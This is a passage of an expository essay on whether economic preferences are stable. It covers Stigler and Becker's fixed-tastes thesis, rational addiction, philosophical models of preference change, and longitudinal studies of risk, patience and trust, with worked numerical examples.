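Knowledge and skills suited to one way of life are a kind of capital, and replacing them is rarely worthwhile when a change will soon pass. Stigler and Becker therefore expect people to respond little to temporary changes and more to permanent ones. They also expect a permanent change, such as economic development, to affect the young more than the old, because older people have more invested in the old ways and fewer years to benefit from learning new ones. The common explanation, that the young are seduced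 by Western life, fits this difference equally well. The two explanations lead to different predictions when a change is plainly temporary, since the young could still be seduced but learning new skills would not be worth it.

### What advertising does

Stigler and Becker reject Galbraith's view that advertising shapes tastes, and argue that it changes what people believe they get from a product. If a unit of the product yields g units of a commodity and costs p, the commodity has a shadow price of p/g. Advertising that convinces a buyer that g is higher lowers this price for her, so she wants more of the commodity even though her tastes haven't changed.

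A jeweller's customers want prestige, which they can also get from large cars, expensive furs or elaborate parties. Suppose competition among these sources fixes the price of prestige at £50 a unit. If buyers believe a necklace provides two units, it sells for £100. If an advertising campaign convinces them that it provides three, it sells for £150. A jeweller who sells 1,000 necklaces would therefore pay up to £50,000 for the campaign. By contrast, in the textbook model of perfect competition, firms have no reason to advertise because buyers already know everything about the products.

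Now suppose that the jeweller faces less competition, so that supplying 50% more prestige lowers the price of prestige to £40. The necklace then sells for £120, and the campaign is worth only £20,000. Stigler and Becker conclude that firms can gain more from advertising in more competitive markets, whereas critics of advertising tend to associate it with monopoly. They add in a footnote that this may not hold if firms with more competitors also find it harder to differentiate their products.

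On this account, the customers may be wrong about the necklace. Stigler and Becker allow for knowledge that is "real or fancied", and their buyers respond to what they believe. An advertiser can therefore mislead people whose tastes never change, so assuming constant tastes does not show whether advertising benefits them.

### Fashion and social distinction

Stigler and Becker suggest that even fashion, which looks like the clearest case of changing taste, comes from a constant desire for social distinction, and that the goods that provide distinction keep changing because others catch up. This explains why clothes have fashions but car pistons, which nobody sees, do not. It also explains why there is more fashion in furniture than in houses, which last too long to replace cheaply.

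They write a person's distinction as R = D + h, where D comes from her social surroundings and h from her own efforts. Suppose D is 60 and h is 40. If a rise in income makes her want 10% more distinction, R must rise from 100 to 110. Her surroundings have not changed, so her own efforts must rise from 40 to 50, or by 25%. Spending on fashion therefore grows faster than her demand for distinction, and fashion looks like a luxury.

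If everyone else has also become richer and spends more on distinction, D falls, say to 55. Even if she settles for 108, she now has to contribute 53. Stigler and Becker therefore predict that people in a rich country such as the United States will give more attention to fashion than people in a poor one such as India, even if their tastes are the same. They call their comments on fashion tentative. The model explains why people chase novelty but does not predict which novelty will catch on.

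### A strategy judged by its results

Stigler and Becker compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They defend this claim as a way of doing research rather than as a statement of fact. An economist who accepts a difference in tastes as an explanation stops there and leaves the rest to psychologists, while one who rejects such explanations keeps looking for differences in prices and incomes. Stigler and Becker ask readers to compare the results of the two approaches.

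Stigler and Becker list things they cannot explain, including inflation, the small number of Jewish farmers, and the fact that blood banks are not responsible for the quality of their blood. If they solved these, they say, the reader would soon think of a dozen more. They treat such cases as work still to do, so a single failure cannot refute the strategy, although a rival that explains more could replace it. The strategy's success would not show that tastes never change. A model of birth rates could predict well from wages and education even if some couples had come to want children less.

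Stigler and Becker claim that assuming tastes differ has illuminated no significant behaviour, and even that using stable preferences consistently leaves no room for discounting the future. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Becker's early work. In *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, his 1992 Nobel lecture, he says his doctoral thesis explained the low wages of minorities partly by other people's "tastes for discrimination", which vary among employers, workers and customers. In 1976 he had been more cautious, granting that preferences may evolve slowly and that sociologists, psychologists and sociobiologists could help to explain how.

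### Bringing the past into the utility function

According to Russell Dabbs, Becker later conceded that the 1977 approach was unsatisfactory because tastes were too important to ignore. He still reprinted the article as the second chapter of his book on the subject. In the summary of a research project, Becker defended the usual assumption that present choices do not depend directly on past ones, calling it a helpful simplification. But he thought it had discouraged economists from studying addictions, work habits and the reasons why children support their elderly parents.

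Becker (1996), in *Accounting for Tastes*, has past experience and social influence build up two stocks, which he calls personal capital and social capital. Personal capital includes the listener's trained ear and the addict's tolerance. Social capital covers the influence of other people, such as the pressure to do what one's friends do. The result is a utility function of the form

U = U(x, P, S),

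where x stands for what a person consumes now, P for her personal capital and S for her social capital. Rogeberg (2003), in *Preferences, Rationality and Welfare in Becker's Extended Utility Approach*, defends this general approach against the philosopher Jon Elster's charge that it is incoherent. The function U stays the same throughout a person's life. Her preferences between one x and another can change, because P and S change.

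For example, a woman might spend one evening a week at either the cinema or a concert. The cinema always gives her a utility of 10. A concert gives her 4, plus 3 for every concert she has been to before, up to a maximum of 13. With no experience of concerts, she prefers the cinema, by 10 to 4. After three concerts, she prefers the concert, by 13 to 10. Her preference has reversed, although the same utility function produced both rankings.

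Becker also assumes that people look ahead and consider how their present choices will shape their later preferences. If she expects only five more evenings out, five concerts would give her a total of 47 and five films 50, so she will choose films. With seven evenings ahead, the totals are 73 and 70, so she does better to sit through the first two concerts, which she enjoys less than a film, for the sake of the later ones. Social capital, S, can also change her preferences. If her friends took up concerts, S would rise and she might prefer concerts from the start.

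In the 1977 version, a trained ear reduces the resources needed to produce appreciation. In the later version it enters the utility function directly, as it already does in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, which Becker wrote with Kevin Murphy in 1988. In *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, Jacobs (2016) reports Spinnewyn's proof that Stigler and Becker's approach is equivalent to a model in which people form habits and foresee their effects. By redefining prices and initial wealth, an economist can turn a model in which past consumption affects present utility into one in which it does not. The two versions then imply the same purchases, as the two models of the tea drinker did, but they allow an economist to say different things. In *Habits, Addictions, and Traditions*, Becker writes openly of the past influencing "the formation of present preferences", where Stigler and Becker would have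 written of skills and prices. Heckman sums up the later position by saying that preferences are stable while their arguments (the things that enter the utility function) change through people's own choices.

People can also differ far more than the comparison with the Rocky Mountains suggests. In his Nobel lecture, Becker mentions an Indian doctor in the United States who may love curry because he grew up with it. A colleague who grew up in Sweden could share his utility function and still dislike curry, because they have different stocks of personal capital. The doctor's parents chose his childhood for him, so Becker had to consider them as well.

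Parents who cannot save enough for old age would like their children to promise to look after them, but courts will not enforce a contract with a child. Becker argues that some parents secure this support by raising their children to feel guilty if they don't help. The guilt makes the children unhappy, which also makes parents who love them worse off. These parents will still instil guilt if it brings in enough support and they value an extra pound in their own old age more than the same pound in their children's hands.

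Loving parents who plan to leave an inheritance have no motive to instil guilt in their children. They could keep an extra pound for themselves by leaving less, so if they have planned well, they value a pound equally whether they keep it or leave it to their children. Using guilt to get a pound from the children would then bring no gain, and the guilt itself would be a loss. The theory therefore predicts which parents will instil guilt, rather than assuming that some families value duty more than others.

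Becker also predicts that public pensions will make family members drift apart emotionally, because parents have less reason to instill loyalty or guilt in their children if the state will support them in old age. He does not test this in the lecture. He also lists other changes that weaken family ties, including greater wealth, smaller families, more divorce and people moving further from home. Where pensions were introduced during these changes, families would have drifted apart anyway, so a test would have to compare families that differ in their pensions but are alike in these other respects.

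## Can fixed tastes explain every change in behaviour?

Addiction is a hard case for fixed tastes, because someone who has smoked for ten years seems to want cigarettes in a way she did not before she started. Becker and Kevin Murphy tried to explain it with a utility function that never changes, and other economists have tested their theory at length. Philosophers have asked more generally whether a modeller can attribute every possible behaviour to fixed tastes and, if so, how much such an explanation still rules out.

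### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, take rationality to mean "a consistent plan to maximize utility over time". They write a person's utility at time t as

U(t) = u[c(t), S(t), y(t)],

where c is her consumption of the addictive good, y is her consumption of everything else, and S is the consumption capital that her past use of c has built up. *Becker, Grossman, and Murphy (1991) on Rational Addiction* (2015), an outline of a later article, describes this as an account of addiction based entirely on standard rational choice.

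The stock S makes a smoker worse off than she would be if she had never smoked, and it makes each further cigarette worth more to her. If smoking more this year therefore leads her to smoke more next year, economists call the pattern adjacent complementarity. Becker and Murphy define addiction by this effect of past use on present use, so the same good can be addictive for one person and not for another.

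In a simple version of the model, only last year's smoking matters. Let cₜ be the packs a woman smokes per month in year t, and let her utility from smoking, in pounds, be acₜ − ½cₜ² + kcₜcₜ₋₁ − gcₜ₋₁. The term with k makes a pack more valuable to her if she smoked a lot last year, and the term with g is the harm that last year's smoking does her now. She gives next year's utility a weight of β. Her best plan is to smoke up to the point where one more pack, including its effects next year, is worth exactly its price pₜ:

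a − cₜ + kcₜ₋₁ + β(kcₜ₊₁ − g) = pₜ.

Rearranging gives

cₜ = (a − βg − pₜ) + kcₜ₋₁ + βkcₜ₊₁.

Economists estimate equations of this form. Next year's smoking appears in them because a pack smoked now makes next year's packs more enjoyable, and this matters more to a smoker the more she plans to smoke next year. If she ignored the future, β would be zero and the last term would disappear. A positive coefficient on future consumption therefore distinguishes a rational addict from one who ignores the future.

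Suppose k is 0.4, β is 0.9 and a − βg is 10.8. At a price of £6, the smoker smokes 20 packs a month. If the price rises permanently to £7, she cuts down to 17.9 packs in the first year and 16.8 in the second, and settles at 15.8. If she expects the higher price to last only a year, she cuts down only to 18.8. If the government announces the permanent rise a year in advance, she cuts down to 19.1 before the price changes, whereas a smoker who ignored the future would keep smoking 20 until then.

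When complementarity is strong enough, some levels of consumption become unstable. A smoker might stay at 8 packs a month if nothing disturbed her, but drift down to none from 7 and up to 30 from 9. An anxious month that takes her from 7 packs to 9 could then start an addiction that outlasts the anxiety. Becker and Murphy use this instability to explain why stress can bring on an addiction and why people end strong addictions by going "cold turkey". Each cigarette helps maintain the stock of past consumption that makes the next one attractive, so a heavy smoker who finds quitting worthwhile may do best to stop all at once.

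### Cigarettes and milk

In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (1994), Becker, Grossman and Murphy estimated the equation from cigarette sales in American states. They found that a lasting 10% rise in price reduces smoking by about 4% in the short run and 7.5% in the long run, nearly twice as much, as in the example above. Someone who smoked purely out of habit would also take years to adjust, so the evidence for rational addiction in particular was that smoking also responded to future prices.

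In *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the same kind of test to milk and found that milk looked addictive too. They concluded that the test tends to produce spurious evidence of addiction when economists use aggregate data.

Suppose a country's milk consumption drifts slowly around an average, with each year's deviation equal to 0.9 times the previous year's plus a random shock, and nobody plans ahead. The best linear prediction of one year's deviation from those of the years before and after gives each a weight of 0.9/(1 + 0.9²), or about 0.5. An economist who interpreted these weights using the equation above would wrongly conclude that milk drinkers were forward-looking addicts. Researchers usually try to avoid this error by using past and future prices to predict consumption in the neighbouring years, but prices can drift too.

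Gruber and Köszegi (2001) found better evidence of foresight in *Is addiction rational?*. They studied cigarette tax increases that American states had enacted but not yet brought into force, and smokers cut back before the tax rose. A gradual decline in smoking would not explain a fall that coincided with the announcements.

Gruber and Köszegi also built a model in which smokers are dynamically inconsistent, meaning that they plan to quit but prefer to put it off when the time comes. These smokers cut down when they expect higher prices too, so such foresight does not by itself favour Becker and Murphy's model. Becker and Murphy's smoker is already doing what is best for her, so only harm to other people can justify taxing her cigarettes. But a tax can make Gruber and Köszegi's smoker better off by her own standards, and they estimated that this raises the best tax by at least a dollar a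 pack.

These tests bear on whether smokers look ahead, not on whether their tastes stay fixed. A smoker who foresaw that her taste for cigarettes would grow would respond to future prices in the same way as one whose utility function never changed.

Ole Rogeberg had defended the coherence of Becker's general approach against Jon Elster, but he attacked this application of it in *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (2004). In the original theory, an addict knows exactly how the drug will affect her and takes more and more of it because that is her best plan. Rogeberg thinks such assumptions are wildly inaccurate and that economists justify them selectively with ad hoc stories. Elster objects that many addicts are ambivalent and look for ways to control themselves, which they would not need to do if they were carrying out their own best plans.

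Some economists who work with the theory have responded by relaxing its assumptions. In *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret* (1995), Orphanides and Zervos assume people do not initially know whether they are prone to addiction, so some try a drug, become addicted and regret it. Others claim less for the theory. When Melberg and Rogeberg surveyed researchers who had published on rational addiction, 73% thought it enriched consumer theory and 44% thought it was useful for predicting total consumption, but only 27% thought it gave evidence that addictions are rational and maximise welfare. A treasury can use the model to forecast tobacco revenue without assuming that smokers carry out lifetime plans, but an economist who defends it only as a forecasting tool cannot also use it to argue that addicts are as well off as they could be.

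### Information, opinion and desire

Becker's programme assumes that people's tastes stay constant through every change in what they choose. Richard Bradley examines this claim in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), using three models that differ in what can change. In classical conditioning, preferences change only because the agent receives new information. Jeffrey conditioning also lets her prior beliefs change, but keeps her fundamental desires fixed. Generalised conditioning lets those desires change too.

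All three can use a formula from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which assigns a degree of belief P and a desirability V to every proposition. If E₁, E₂ and so on are possibilities of which exactly one is true, the desirability of X is

V(X) = Σᵢ P(Eᵢ | X) × V(X and Eᵢ).

The desirability of X is the average desirability of the different ways X could come true, with each way weighted by how likely it is if X is true.

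For example, a woman is deciding whether to spend Saturday at the beach or at a museum. She likes crowds, and other things being equal she slightly prefers the museum:

| | Crowded | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Beach | 8 | 2 |
| Museum | 10 | 4 |

She thinks the beach has an 80% chance of being crowded and the museum only 20%. The beach therefore has a desirability of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, and the museum has 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2. She plans to go to the beach.

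How desirable she finds the museum depends on whether admission is free that day. She thinks there is a one in eight chance that it is, with a 90% chance of a crowd if admission is free and a 10% chance if not. Then she reads in the newspaper that admission is free. She updates by classical conditioning, replacing each degree of belief P(X) with P(X | E), where E is what she has learnt. The chance of a crowd rises to 90%, the museum's desirability rises to 9.4, and she goes there instead.

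If she only half hears a remark about free admission, there may be nothing that she has learnt for certain. Jeffrey conditioning covers this case. *Desire Beyond Belief*, a paper on how belief and desire are related, gives the rule as

P′(X) = Σᵢ P(X | Eᵢ) × P′(Eᵢ),

where P′ stands for the new degrees of belief. If the remark raises her estimate of the chance of free admission to one half, the chance of a crowd at the museum becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The museum's desirability is then 7, just above the beach's 6.8. The rule does not ask where the new estimate came from, so it can also describe someone who simply changes her opinion.

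Suppose instead that she hears nothing about admission, but after a bereavement she finds crowds painful. The desirabilities of a crowded and a quiet day swap, so the beach is now worth 2 if crowded and 8 if quiet, and the museum 4 if crowded and 10 if quiet. With her original beliefs, the beach now has a desirability of 3.2 and the museum 8.8. Modelling this change requires generalised conditioning, because no belief has changed. Some of her attitudes stay fixed, because she still ranks the museum two points above the beach, whether both are crowded or both are quiet.

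She ends up at the museum in all three cases, but as with the coffee drinker's switch to tea, the cases differ in what would reverse her choice. If she learned that the museum was charging after all, she would go back to the beach in the first two cases, but not after the bereavement.

### What information cannot do

New information can change whether a person prefers the beach or the museum, because she does not know exactly what either would be like. If the descriptions of two outcomes already cover everything she cares about, new information cannot change which one she prefers.

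To see why, let w and w′ be two such outcomes, and suppose she ranks w higher. When she learns E, the new desirability of any proposition X is the old desirability of "X and E". If E leaves w possible, then w already includes E, because w settles everything relevant. So "w and E" is just w, and its desirability has not changed. The same is true of w′, so she still ranks w above w′. Learning E can only rule outcomes out or change how likely they are. Jeffrey conditioning also changes the weights in the formula but not the desirabilities of complete outcomes.

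The bereaved woman used to prefer a crowded museum to a quiet one, and now she prefers the quiet one. If the descriptions "crowded museum" and "quiet museum" include everything that matters to her, no information could have produced the change. To keep her tastes fixed, a modeller would have to find something that matters to her and that the descriptions leave out.

The argument assumes that becoming more confident of an outcome does not make it more or less desirable. Stefánsson's *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* discusses a principle of this kind, the Invariance assumption that a proposition's desirability does not depend on whether it is true. A person who loses interest in a prize as soon as she is certain of winning it seems to violate this assumption. For preference changes that start with a change in belief, Bradley's *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007) relies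 on the related condition that learning E must not alter what the agent prefers on the supposition that E is true. The woman who reads about free admission satisfies this condition if the news does not change how she would compare the museum with the beach on a day when admission is free.

Desires would also depend on information if a rational person desired something exactly as much as she believed it to be good. David Lewis rejected this thesis. If it were true, the bereaved woman's desires might have changed because she learnt that crowds are bad. Stefánsson notes that Lewis's arguments depend heavily on the Invariance assumption, so someone who rejects that assumption can resist them. The thesis would still be little help to an economist, because the woman cannot look up whether crowds are good the way she can look up whether the museum charges for admission.

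### Music heard at forty

A defender of fixed tastes can always describe the outcomes in more detail. A man might prefer rock to opera at twenty and opera to rock at forty. If the alternatives are "rock heard at twenty", "opera heard at twenty", "rock heard at forty" and "opera heard at forty", he could have had the same ranking of all four his whole life.

A single, unchanging utility function can fit any record of choices perfectly if each alternative is labelled with its date, because no dated alternative comes up twice. The modeller can assign a utility of 1 to whatever the person chose on each date and 0 to everything they turned down.

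If tastes can be defined separately for each year, past choices no longer predict anything. Suppose a man goes to either a rock festival or an opera festival every year for ten years. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible records of his choices. If he always strictly prefers one kind of music and his ranking never changes, only two can occur: ten rock festivals or ten opera festivals. If his ranking may change once, 20 can occur. If he has a fixed ranking of dated options, such as "rock in year one" and "rock in year two", all 1,024 can occur. The model that allows one change of taste therefore predicts far more than the model with fixed, dated tastes, which rules out no record.

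A finer description of the alternatives can help explain a change in behaviour. In Becker's model, a listener who has been to three concerts faces a different alternative from one who has been to none, but the number of past concerts follows from her earlier choices, and the model assumes that each concert has a definite effect. "Music heard at forty" could work similarly if ageing changed people's hearing in a way that made opera more pleasant. People whose hearing changed early should then switch early, and people whose hearing stayed sharp should not switch. If the only evidence that age matters is that this man switched at forty, the new description just records what he did.

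One way to keep tastes fixed is to describe outcomes in finer detail and allow the agent's information to change. What looked like a complete outcome is then treated as a gamble over more detailed ones, and an apparent change of taste is treated as a response to new information about which of them to expect. Dietrich and List (2010) argue in *Where do preferences come from?* that this approach cannot work in general.

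One difficulty is that the agent must have assigned a probability to every relevant detail from the start. If a man comes to love opera because of something in the singing that he had never imagined, he cannot have assigned it a probability beforehand. Another is that someone whose preferences change only through information always sticks to his plans unless he learns something new. Dietrich and List give the example of a man fighting alcoholism who stays out of a bar because he predicts that he would be tempted to drink wine once inside. He expects his preference to reverse even though he does not expect to learn anything about wine. The case resembles Elster's objection to rational addiction, since the man is trying to restrain his later self.

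Their third objection is that learning rules out possibilities permanently, so it cannot easily explain why someone switches back and forth between two preferences as his surroundings change. A defender of fixed tastes can answer that the person gets new information about each occasion, as when weather forecasts send someone to the beach one week and to the museum the next. Dietrich and List grant that this is possible if the model includes enough alternatives, but they find it implausible that anyone has beliefs and preferences about so many. That will not worry an economist who regards preferences as only a summary of behaviour.

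If preferences are states of mind, a drug's effects on the brain are more direct evidence about whether preferences change. Heroin could well alter whatever in a person's brain makes her prefer one thing to another. A model with fixed tastes may fit her purchases, but that is no reason to think the drug left her preferences unchanged. Bradley adds that the beliefs a modeller has to invent to keep tastes constant may be just as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace.

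### Fixed weights and shifting attention

Dietrich and List propose a theory in which preferences really do change but something else about the person stays the same. People form preferences by attending to certain properties of the alternatives. Dietrich and List call these properties motivationally salient, and write M for the set of them that moves the agent at a given time. A stable "weighing relation" ranks combinations of properties. The agent considers x at least as good as y when

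{properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has},

where ≥ stands for the weighing relation. If M changes, her preferences may change too, but the weighing relation does not.

In their example, an agent chooses between cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. She ranks the combinations in this order: sweet and healthy, healthy only, sweet only, neither. She is choosing between an unhealthy sweet cake and a healthy cake that is not sweet. She knows which is healthy, but her choice depends on which properties motivate her. If only sweetness does, she compares "sweet only" with "neither" and takes the sweet cake. If health does too, she compares "sweet only" with "healthy only" and takes the healthy one.

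The same idea can explain a change in how someone treats other people. Suppose two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose also that one player always ranks outcomes by adding up the payoffs that are salient to her. If only her own payoff is salient, she does better to defect whatever the other player does, getting 3 instead of 2 or 1 instead of 0. If the other player's payoff becomes salient too, she does better to cooperate, because the total is then 4 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 3 rather than 2 if the other player defects.

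Features can lose salience as well as gain it. In *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, Dietrich and List (2011) describe a poor person who grows rich, stops caring about features of policies that matter to the poor, and starts to care about luxury, though he may remember everything he ever knew about poverty. They also describe a businessman who survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity. They think he did not decide this simply because the crash taught him a new fact.

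In this version of their theory, alternatives vary along several dimensions, and the utility of an alternative x is the sum of its values on the salient ones:

uₛ(x) = Σ vⱼ(xⱼ), adding over every dimension j in the salient set S.

Suppose the businessman values his firm at 8 for its pay, 1 for time with his family and 1 for the good it does, and values running a charity at 2, 2 and 9. When only pay matters to him, he prefers the firm by 8 to 2. If the crash makes the good he does salient too, he prefers the charity by 11 to 9. Any of eight sets of these dimensions could be salient, and the same three value functions determine his ranking for each. For instance, if only pay and family time were salient, he would prefer the firm by 9 to 4. Evidence from one period of his life can therefore support predictions about another, even though his preferences have changed in between.

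To make these predictions, an observer needs some way to tell which properties are salient to the agent. Dietrich and List suggest linking the salient properties to circumstances the observer can identify, such as a person's role or how someone presents the choice to her. They also show that quite weak assumptions give the theory some testable content. If no more than three properties can be salient at once, an agent can sort alternatives into at most 2³, or eight, levels, so a strict ranking of nine cakes would refute that assumption. If every circumstance made the same properties salient, the theory would reduce to the ordinary theory of fixed preferences.

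Their theory also assumes that a newly salient property cannot change the agent's preference between two alternatives that both lack it. When health becomes salient, the woman should not reverse her ranking of two unhealthy cakes. If she does, because thinking about health has put her off anything sweet, a modeller could save the theory by adding a property such as "sweet and bad for you". In the 2011 paper, Dietrich and List accept a reading of their axioms on which a violation shows only that the modeller has divided up the dimensions wrongly. That reading has the same problem as "music heard at forty". They also offer a second reading, on which salience has its own psychological content and experiments could refute the axioms. The theory needs this second reading to explain behaviour.

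Dietrich and List point out that a defender of stable preferences could accept nearly all of this by describing the weighing relation as a fixed preference among alternatives as the agent perceives them. Someone who sees no difference between a café latte and an Australian flat white is indifferent between the two. If she later notices a difference, she may prefer one of them without any change in what she fundamentally wants. Dietrich and List think psychological evidence may be needed to decide between the two descriptions. Neither description includes a fixed ranking of the drinks on the menu, so an economist needs to know how the customer sees them to predict her order.

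### Keeping a changed ranking consistent

A theory can allow fundamental preferences to change and still limit how they change. Someone who ranks book A above B and B above C, and then comes to prefer C to A, has to change at least one other preference to avoid a cycle. She could move C to the top, giving C, A, B, or move A to the bottom, giving B, C, A. Each of these reverses two of her three original comparisons, while C, B, A would reverse all three. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that people should change their preferences as little as possible, which rules out C, B, A but allows either of the other two. His model therefore also specifies which alternatives the agent is more willing to reconsider. For example, if she changed her mind because she reread A, it is natural to move A.

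Generalised conditioning also describes how one change spreads through the rest of a person's attitudes. In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff compares Bradley's version of this model with Hansson's. He considers Bradley's unrealistic and objects that it leaves out an important way in which preferences change, as well as information about which alternatives are similar and which comparisons the agent has not yet made. Both models start from a change that has already happened and limit what can follow from it. Neither predicts, for example, that a bereavement will make someone dislike crowds, so they cannot replace Becker's search for causes.

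### Arguing about tastes

Stigler and Becker's Latin title means that there is no disputing about tastes. Emmett (2006) drops the "non" in *De gustibus est disputandum* and imagines, in Frank Knight's style, how Knight might have replied. Knight was a leading Chicago economist of an earlier generation who died in 1972, five years before their article appeared. Knight himself had argued in the 1920s that people want not only to satisfy their existing wants but also to have better ones.

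Models with fixed tastes have difficulty explaining how a person can be persuaded to change what she wants, even when they describe her situation in more detail. A smoker may ask whether she ought to enjoy smoking as much as she does, talk it over with a friend, and come to want cigarettes less. An economist can fit her later purchases with a fixed utility function by treating the conversation as news about cigarettes or as an addition to her social capital. But if she already knew every fact her friend mentioned, the conversation gave her no news, and treating it as social capital does not distinguish being persuaded by a good argument from giving in to pressure.

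## How stable are people's preferences in fact?

Fixed tastes can fit any record of choices if the modeller describes the options finely enough. To test whether tastes stay fixed, researchers have asked the same people the same questions, or offered them the same gambles, months or years apart. Most of these studies measure willingness to take risks, patience, and trust or generosity, which economists call risk, time and social preferences. Group averages often change little from one year to the next, but individual answers change a good deal more, partly because the questions measure preferences badly.

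### Telling change from noise

The usual measure of stability is the test-retest correlation, which shows how well people keep their positions relative to one another. It is 1 when the earlier and later scores have an exact, increasing linear relationship, and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

Suppose three people rate their willingness to take risks at 2, 4 and 6 out of 10. If they answer 3, 5 and 7 a year later, the correlation is 1, although all three have changed. If they answer 6, 4 and 2, the group average is still 4, although two of them have swapped places. Researchers therefore need both the correlation and the average. Schildberg-Hörisch (2018) notes in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* that psychologists count a trait as stable if people keep their rank, even if their levels change. An economist who predicts from an unchanged utility function needs the levels to stay the same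 too.

Measurement error lowers the correlation even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose each score is the person's true preference plus a random error. The reliability R of the measure is the share of the differences between people's scores that comes from their true preferences:

R = Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error)).

If the errors on the two occasions are unrelated to each other and to the preferences, then

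observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂).

For example, if the error has three times the variance of the true preferences, R is 0.25 on both occasions. People whose preferences never changed would then show a correlation of only 0.25. If the researcher observes 0.20, the true correlation is 0.20/0.25, or 0.8.

Two interviews give only one correlation, which is not enough to estimate both the reliability of the answers and the amount of real change. With three or more, researchers can separate the two, because random error lowers the correlation equally over one year and over ten, while lasting changes in preference lower it more as time passes.

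### Patience at a Boston tax centre

In *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, Meier and Sprenger (2015) studied low-income people who came to a Boston centre for free help with their tax returns. In 2007 and again in 2008, they offered each participant 22 choices between $50 later and a smaller sum sooner. One in ten participants, picked at random, received the money from one of their choices.

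About 55% of those asked preferred $35 at once to $50 a month later, but only about 40% preferred $35 in six months to $50 in seven. Someone who chooses the $35 in the first case and the $50 in the second is dynamically inconsistent, like the smokers who keep putting off quitting. Her preferences can still be stable from year to year if she gives the same two answers every time.

The group's answers were almost identical in the two years. Among the 203 people who took part both times and answered consistently within each list, 73% of individual choices were the same, and the correlation between the two years' choices was 0.46.

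To judge whether 0.46 is high or low, Meier and Sprenger simulated people with constant preferences who sometimes make mistakes, especially when two options are close in value. With the error rate they estimated from their own data, the simulated correlation was 0.09. They probably overestimated that rate, because they assumed that everyone was equally patient and so counted real differences between people as mistakes. With a lower rate, closer to those found in other experiments, the simulated correlation was 0.45.

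Constant preferences and a moderate number of mistakes could therefore produce the observed correlation. But even at the lower rate, more than 99% of the simulated people contradicted themselves within a single list, for instance by refusing $47 now for $50 later and then accepting $44 now. Only 14% of the real participants did this. They may have taken care to answer an ordered list consistently. Something besides random error, such as a mood or a taste, may also have stayed the same while they filled in the form and changed by the following year.

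Incomes rose by at least 30% for more than a quarter of the 203 returning participants and fell by at least 30% for about a sixth. But changes in income, employment and family size barely helped predict whose choices would change. The returning participants were older, better paid and more educated than those who did not return, so their stability may not be typical.

### Asking about risk and offering gambles

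The largest body of evidence is about risk. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 57 samples with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference. They divided the measures into three types and estimated the reliability of each:

| Type of measure | Example | Reliability | Average correlation between measures of this type |
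|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | "Are you generally a person who is willing to take risks?" | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Frequency | Number of alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behaviour | Choices between lotteries | 0.25 | 0.20 |

To separate error from change, they fitted a curve to correlations over intervals of up to about 20 years. We can write the curve as

r(t) = R × [1 − c(1 − sᵗ)],

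where t is the number of years between measurements, c is the share of the true differences between people that can change, and s says how much of the changeable part carries over from one year to the next. Suppose c is 0.4 and s is 0.8. A measure with a reliability of 0.6 then has a correlation of 0.55 after one year and 0.39 after ten, and never falls below 0.36. With a reliability of 0.25, the figures are 0.23 after one year and 0.16 after ten, although preferences have changed by exactly the same amount.

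Bagaïni and colleagues found that the amount and speed of change looked similar for all three types of measure. The low correlations for lottery tasks therefore come mostly from noise and are poor evidence that people's tastes for risk are unusually changeable. The estimate for these tasks is less certain than the others because only 1,674 of the 74,264 correlations involved them, and most of those covered short intervals. In the attitude surveys, stability peaked in middle age.

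A reliable measure may also reflect something other than a taste for risk. Questions about smoking had a reliability of 0.91, compared with only 0.18 for questions about unethical behaviour, but a smoker may give the same answer every year because she is addicted.

Measures of different types hardly agree with each other, with correlations of around 0.1 or lower. Noise alone cannot explain this. If an attitude question with a reliability of 0.61 and a lottery task with a reliability of 0.25 measured the same preference, the formula implies that they would correlate at √(0.61 × 0.25), or 0.39. A correlation of 0.1 suggests that the underlying traits are correlated at only about 0.26. Anderson and Mellor (2009), in *Are risk preferences stable?*, likewise found that most people showed different risk preferences in a paid experiment and in survey questions about hypothetical gambles.

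Two measures of risk preference can move in opposite directions. Adema, Nikolka and colleagues (2022), in *On the stability of risk preferences*, questioned students in four countries before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. During the pandemic, the students described themselves as less willing to take risks but took more risk in a paid lottery task, so the two measures cannot both have tracked a single general taste for risk. The students may have been thinking of infection or unemployment when they answered the general question, and neither has much to do with a small lottery.

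### Paraguayan villages over eight years

*Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences* (Chuang and Schechter, 2015) collects the correlations over time that earlier studies reported. In studies of more than 100 people, the correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.55 for risk and from 0.09 to 0.68 for patience. The only study of social preferences that large followed 196 people in Vietnam for six years and found correlations of 0.12 to 0.28. The true figures may be lower, because researchers who find no correlation are less likely to write up their results and journals are less likely to accept them.

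Chuang and Schechter compared answers that villagers in rural Paraguay gave between 2002 and 2010, when the two interviewed them for other purposes. The villagers played games, including a dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum of money to give to another household.

| What they measured | Interval | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, two different gambles | 5 years | 140 | 0.07 |
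| Risk, same hypothetical gambles | 2 years | 49 | −0.06 |
| Patience, same hypothetical choices | 2 years | 49 | 0.43 |
| Generosity, anonymous dictator game | 2 years | 41 | −0.11 |
| Survey: trust in fellow villagers | 5 years | 123 | 0.14 |
| Survey: trust in fellow villagers | 2 years | 49 | 0.53 |
| Survey: trust in fellow villagers | 8 years | 39 | 0.44 |

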